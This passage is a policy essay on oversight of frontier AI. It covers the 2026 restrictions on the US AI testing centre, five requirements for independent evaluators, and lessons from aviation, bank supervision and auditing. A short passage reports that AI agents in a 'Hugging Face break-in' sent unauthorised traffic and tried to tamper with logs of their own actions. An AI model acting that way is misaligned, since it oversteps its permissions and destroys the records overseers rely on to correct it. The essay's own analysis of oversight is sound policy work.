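The dispute can be partly tested. A government could introduce AI in some randomly chosen offices a year before the others, then test both groups without AI on cases with known answers. It could also plant a few errors in the AI's output, count how many each office catches, and record how often staff consult one another. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, the offices with AI should do worse on all three measures within a year or two, even as their daily output rises. The test has to start soon because it requires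 offices that still work without AI.

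## What institutions need in order to sustain the capacity

A testing agency can lose its leaders, its independence and its permission to publish while its staff remain as skilled as ever. In 2026 this happened to CAISSI, the American government's AI testing centre.

### How CAISSI stopped publishing

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of the centre, then called CAISI, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the office that oversees the centre, then also became the centre's acting director.

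In May the centre announced it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Fall said independent, rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). The White House then told the centre to take the announcement down while officials finished an executive order on AI security.

President Trump signed that order on June 2. Soon afterwards Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. Its staff kept testing models for the government. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but in November the centre was still not publishing.

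By then the centre's officials were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. The evidence comes from two anonymous former officials, though the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement is hard to check because there may be no written order for a court or committee to examine.

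The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If each tester cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people, with nothing left for computing. In June a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets on January 3. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, slightly more than AISI gets now, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

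### Secrecy and closeness to the White House

There are good security reasons for keeping some of this work secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, and some tests draw on classified knowledge of weapons. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption* reports that the White House has argued that parts of its evaluations therefore have to stay secret, and that its spokesperson added that the government does not need to broadcast unclassified material either.

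Security agencies also have abilities a small civilian office lacks. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. He says private testers can help developers but don't have the capacity or security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Trump's Super Intelligence Force reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A warning that reaches them within a day might achieve more than a public report that no senior official reads.

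The main argument against this arrangement is that officials who control a finding can change or bury it. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared the White House would do so to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, adds that treating model safety as a security matter gives less priority to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

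Officials could also use test results against a company they dislike. In June the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. Nothing indicates that the centre's tests played a part, but a developer that expects officials to use its results in an unrelated dispute has a reason to share as little as possible.

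The rules are secret as well as the results. Under the June order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The White House says it finished the framework for this access around August 1 but hasn't published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out its argument that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Such control would go further than the order, which expressly rules out compulsory licensing. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials follow the order.

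The government later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, reports that the government withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself.

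Security concerns justify withholding attack methods and classified details, but not a test's existence, its broad result or the programme's rules. Britain's AISI published the results of its Zero Energy test without publishing the attacks. Americans learned from AISI how well an American model could hack, while the US agency, CAISI, published nothing.

### Five requirements

CAISI's troubles and the limits developers have put on outside investigators suggest five requirements for bodies that check frontier AI. The last column is a rough judgement.

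| Requirement | Failure that shows the need | How to test it | CAISSI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected funding and staff | Three people led CAISSI within a few months, on a budget of $10 million | Does the money last several years, and does the director have a fixed term? | Not met |
| Independence from developers and from the government of the day | Officials stopped publication by asking | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the people who judge? | Not met |
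| Guaranteed access | OpenAI decided how long outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face break-in on site | Can the body examine an internal model if the developer objects? | Partly met, through voluntary agreements |
| A duty to publish or explain | The main federal source of public assessments went silent for months | Does a deadline force out either the result or a reason for withholding it? | Not met |
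| More than one body able to raise an alarm | No other federal body was publishing comparable assessments | Would a warning still get out if one body's superiors suppressed it? | Partly met, through AISI, nonprofits and the states |

Funding protects an agency only if nobody can threaten to withdraw it over an unwelcome finding. A levy on developers, at a rate fixed by law, is one way to arrange this. If their combined sales were $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million. But an agency that cannot lose its money can become slow or complacent, so the legislature should be able to change the agency's mandate, though only by a public vote.

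*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) borrows a test of independence from NASA. When faulty software could kill astronauts, a separate team checks it, with its own managers and budget. CAISSI meets the first condition because it has its own technical staff, but its managers answer to a cabinet department and now, it seems, to the White House as well.

An agency that depends on the government can also become dependent on developers. When officials restricted the centre in June, OpenAI was among the companies that pressed them to preserve the centre's power. OpenAI may well have been right, but an agency that needs the support of a company it tests has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Legal protection would reduce both kinds of dependence.

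An agency shouldn't be fully independent of elected government, because voters should be able to influence whether it spends more effort on biological weapons or on fraud. A government can reasonably set those priorities in public, but it shouldn't interfere with the agency's findings.

Evaluators need enough time and understanding to use the access they are guaranteed. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's own engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. If people with full access needed two months, an outside team that visits for a few days can easily miss the same problem. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA longer, with 30 days for each covered model and a possible 30 more, but only before release or after major changes.

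A duty to publish can allow for secrets. An agency might have 60 days to release either a summary or a notice stating the model's name, the reason for the delay and the date of the next decision. Before the Swedish parliament votes on a proposed law, senior judges on a body called Lagrådet say publicly whether it is sound. They can't stop the law, but the public can see when the government ignores their advice.

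### Aviation's investigators and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers the best-developed example of institutions that learn from failure. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a crash in roughly these steps:

1. The airline or air traffic control notifies the board, which sends a team.
2. The team secures the wreckage and the two "black boxes", which record the flight's data and the sounds in the cockpit.
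3. The manufacturer, the airline and the unions supply technical experts, who work under the board's direction. Their lawyers and insurers cannot take part.
4. Investigators establish the facts, publish the supporting records and analyse how the crash happened.
5. The board's members decide on a probable cause and recommend changes. If a danger is urgent, they can make recommendations before the investigation ends.
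6. The Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has 90 days to say in writing whether it will adopt each recommendation addressed to it and, if not, why.

The NTSB investigates plane crashes but leaves the grounding of aircraft to the FAA, which is part of the Department of Transportation. The FAA's own decisions may have contributed to a crash, so Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the department in 1975. People who sue over a crash can't use the board's report as evidence, which makes it easier for witnesses and companies to be candid. International rules let the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered join an investigation abroad, so no single government controls all the expertise.

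This system meets all five requirements fairly well, and parts of it would transfer to AI. An independent board could have the right to secure a developer's logs within hours of a serious incident and to choose its own investigators. The flight recorder is harder to copy, because a recorder cannot rewrite its own data, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with the records of their actions. To be trustworthy, logs would have to be stored where the agents couldn't reach them. Aviation can also learn from a crash because one crash leaves the rest of society intact, which might not be true of a serious AI incident.

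Certification, the approval of an aircraft before it carries passengers, failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. These employees know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, but the manufacturer pays them.

Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically. Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and one faulty sensor could trigger it. Key FAA officials did not know about the change, and the agency let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

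A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia 132 days after the first, bringing the total killed to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators a day later, and the FAA the day after that.

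Delegation caused trouble here because the agency no longer understood the most important part, and because the people checking the work depended on Boeing for their careers. A testing centre with 40 people would have to delegate too, but it could reserve the most dangerous questions for its own staff and recheck a random sample of the rest. Overlapping oversight also helped, since regulators abroad grounded the aircraft before the agency that had certified it did.

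### Banks, mints and saints

*Who Can Say No?* collects 50 older arrangements for checking powerful people and organisations. A jury of goldsmiths has tested the Royal Mint's coins for more than seven centuries, so that the Mint is not the only judge of its own money. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and managers may not punish anyone for it.

Bank supervision is the closest of these to frontier AI, because supervisors work inside the organisation they check. The state or a levy funds them. They can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately withdraw a bank's licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an embedded evaluator without outside funding or the power to order a halt is only an auditor who works on site.

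Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023 even though its Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had voiced concerns for years. The supervisor used many of those powers but never the strongest one. An institution can therefore meet all five requirements and still act too late, so it should also have to record and defend its decisions not to act.

One of the 50 examples, the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, is weaker than it looks. For about four centuries, this official argued against each candidate for sainthood. John Paul II reduced the role in 1983 and canonised more saints than any pope before him. But the same reform simplified the whole procedure, and he wanted more saints, so the reduced role may explain little of the rise.

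Rosenbacke and colleagues call their examples illustrations, not proof that any mechanism would work for AI. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. The examples of failure are more informative than the successes because they show how a check can remain formally in place after it has stopped working.

### Three kinds of auditor

An audit checks whether an organisation's claims are true and its controls work. Public bodies, private firms and a developer's own staff can all conduct audits, but each has different weaknesses.

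| | Public evaluator | Licensed private auditor | Auditor inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual source of money | Taxes or a levy | Fees from the developer | The developer |
| Reports to | Government and, if free to publish, the public | The developer's board, and a regulator if the law says so | The board |
| Main strength | Can combine legal powers with secret information | Can hire quickly and draw on work at several companies | Sees daily work and unreleased models |
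| Main weakness | Political pressure and low pay | Fear of losing the client | Dependence on the employer |

Internal audit is an established practice at banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to staff it: with employees, with outsiders, or with an employee in charge who brings in outside specialists. Employees can see more with less risk of leaks, while outsiders are more credible. The mixed model lets a company give its most sensitive material only to people it trusts, but the company chooses those people.

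How long an audit stays valid depends on what it covers. Gomez and colleagues expect evidence about a model to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to attack it. They expect evidence about security and monitoring to last longer, and evidence about who can halt a release to last longest. They cite a major release about every 110 days, so a developer auditing yearly would release about three models between audits. Yearly audits therefore make much more sense for a company's decision-making than for its models.

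Illinois has passed its audit law, SB 315, and two California bills, described here in their 2025 versions, address the market for auditors. SB 813 would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before they carry out audits that state law requires, and would give people a way to report misconduct.

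SB 813 is appealing because its legal defence gives developers a reason to seek certification without forcing them to. But developers may prefer the most lenient certifier, and if a certifier wrongly approves a model, the defence makes it harder for a court to correct the mistake. AB 1405 is more modest, but its public register would at least show who the auditors are.

An auditor's independence depends heavily on who pays it. Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both companies collapsed. Suppose an AI auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, the report would cost the auditor an expected $3 million. This could affect which doubts even an honest auditor includes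 in the final draft.

Good experimental evidence indicates that payment matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Safety arguments also often lack a right answer, unlike pollution readings.

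Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials remain able to verify compliance and enforce the law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The verification would matter more than the reports, because a regulator that rechecked even one audit in ten could expose a careless auditor. The regulator would need its own skilled staff to do this.

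### The evaluators' own ties

Money is only one way for an evaluator to be close to a developer. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry about AI catastrophes.

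METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to judge the labs' models. They have a point, since few people outside the labs have trained a frontier system.

The two complaints concern opposite errors. A tie to OpenAI might make an investigator too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is extremely dangerous might make them too harsh. These pressures won't cancel out exactly, and readers can't tell from a list of friendships which one prevailed. Readers can judge the work better if evaluators publish their interests, withdraw from cases that involve close relatives, and let a team with different ties repeat the central tests.

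Excluding every evaluator with ties to AI labs would leave hardly anyone. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI, but for paying clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. This would prevent friendliness between reviewers and labs, but rivals have reasons to exaggerate faults and steal secrets.

### What other institutions add

Congress can demand documents and testimony from the executive branch, so it can investigate the officials who control a testing agency, which the agency can't do itself. Congress also decides whether the agency has a legal basis and a budget. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats preparing to take control of both chambers have promised many investigations of AI companies and their ties to the White House.

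Some incoming legislative committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. Legislators also have little time and few technical staff. They can ask why CAISSI stopped publishing, but they need a body like CAISSI to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

Courts can make a government justify its secrecy item by item. In the Protect Democracy case, the government had to list the records it was withholding. The public still hasn't seen the framework, but it now knows that the document is seven pages long and dated July 31, and that the government says none of it can be released. A judge can test that claim, which a testing agency under White House control could hardly do. But courts are slow and act only when someone brings a case.

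Universities train the people other institutions want to hire, and their researchers can criticise a testing method without the permission of the agency that uses it. Sayash Kapoor, who will soon join the University of California, Berkeley, points out that older tests look only at an agent's final result. If an agent booked the right flight but made a serious mistake along the way, those tests would miss it. Academics can spend years developing better methods, but they usually can't use them on unreleased models.

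The press matters most when officials cannot speak openly. The public learned that the White House had silenced the centre, and later that the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, because current or former officials talked to journalists. Without that coverage, the public would have struggled to tell whether the centre had been silenced or had nothing to publish.

### One agency or several

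A single strong agency has advantages over several smaller ones. Few people can build good tests of frontier models, and splitting them among agencies leaves fewer of them for testing. If a country has 40 specialists and each agency needs five for management and security, a single agency would have 35 left for testing. Four agencies of ten would have 20 between them, and none might be large enough to build something like Zero Energy. Developers would also have to hand sensitive models to more people, and each agency could blame the others for a missed fault.

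Overlap can also cause disputes over responsibilities. Some American officials thought the June order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology nonprofit, asks what role government testing has if companies also hire their own evaluators. A government needs to answer that before it creates another office. The Super Intelligence Force is a poor substitute because, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, it has no statutory authority.

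One decision can silence a single agency. More agencies help only if different people control them, since one presidential decision could silence five offices that all answer to the president. It would be much harder to silence a federal agency, a state attorney general and a foreign institute together.

More bodies will also raise more false alarms. If each of five independent bodies had a 10% chance of raising one in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 41%. An alarm should therefore trigger a quick review by others, and only strong evidence should lead to a halt.

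The best arrangement is probably for one well-funded agency to build and run the expensive tests, and for several other institutions to have the power to check its work and warn the public. A legislative office, state authorities and a few accredited universities could have a legal right to see the agency's results, repeat a sample of its tests and tell the public if it withheld something serious. Each of these institutions would need only a small expert team and secure facilities. This would increase the risk of leaks somewhat, but far less than giving every institution copies of the models.

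*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House proposal from June 2026 that would write existing federal programmes into law and let the federal government override state AI laws for three years. A single set of testing rules would spare developers some duplicated work. But an override broad enough to stop states from investigating and suing would remove some of the few American authorities that a president cannot instruct. Congress could unify the testing rules while preserving states' powers to investigate and sue.
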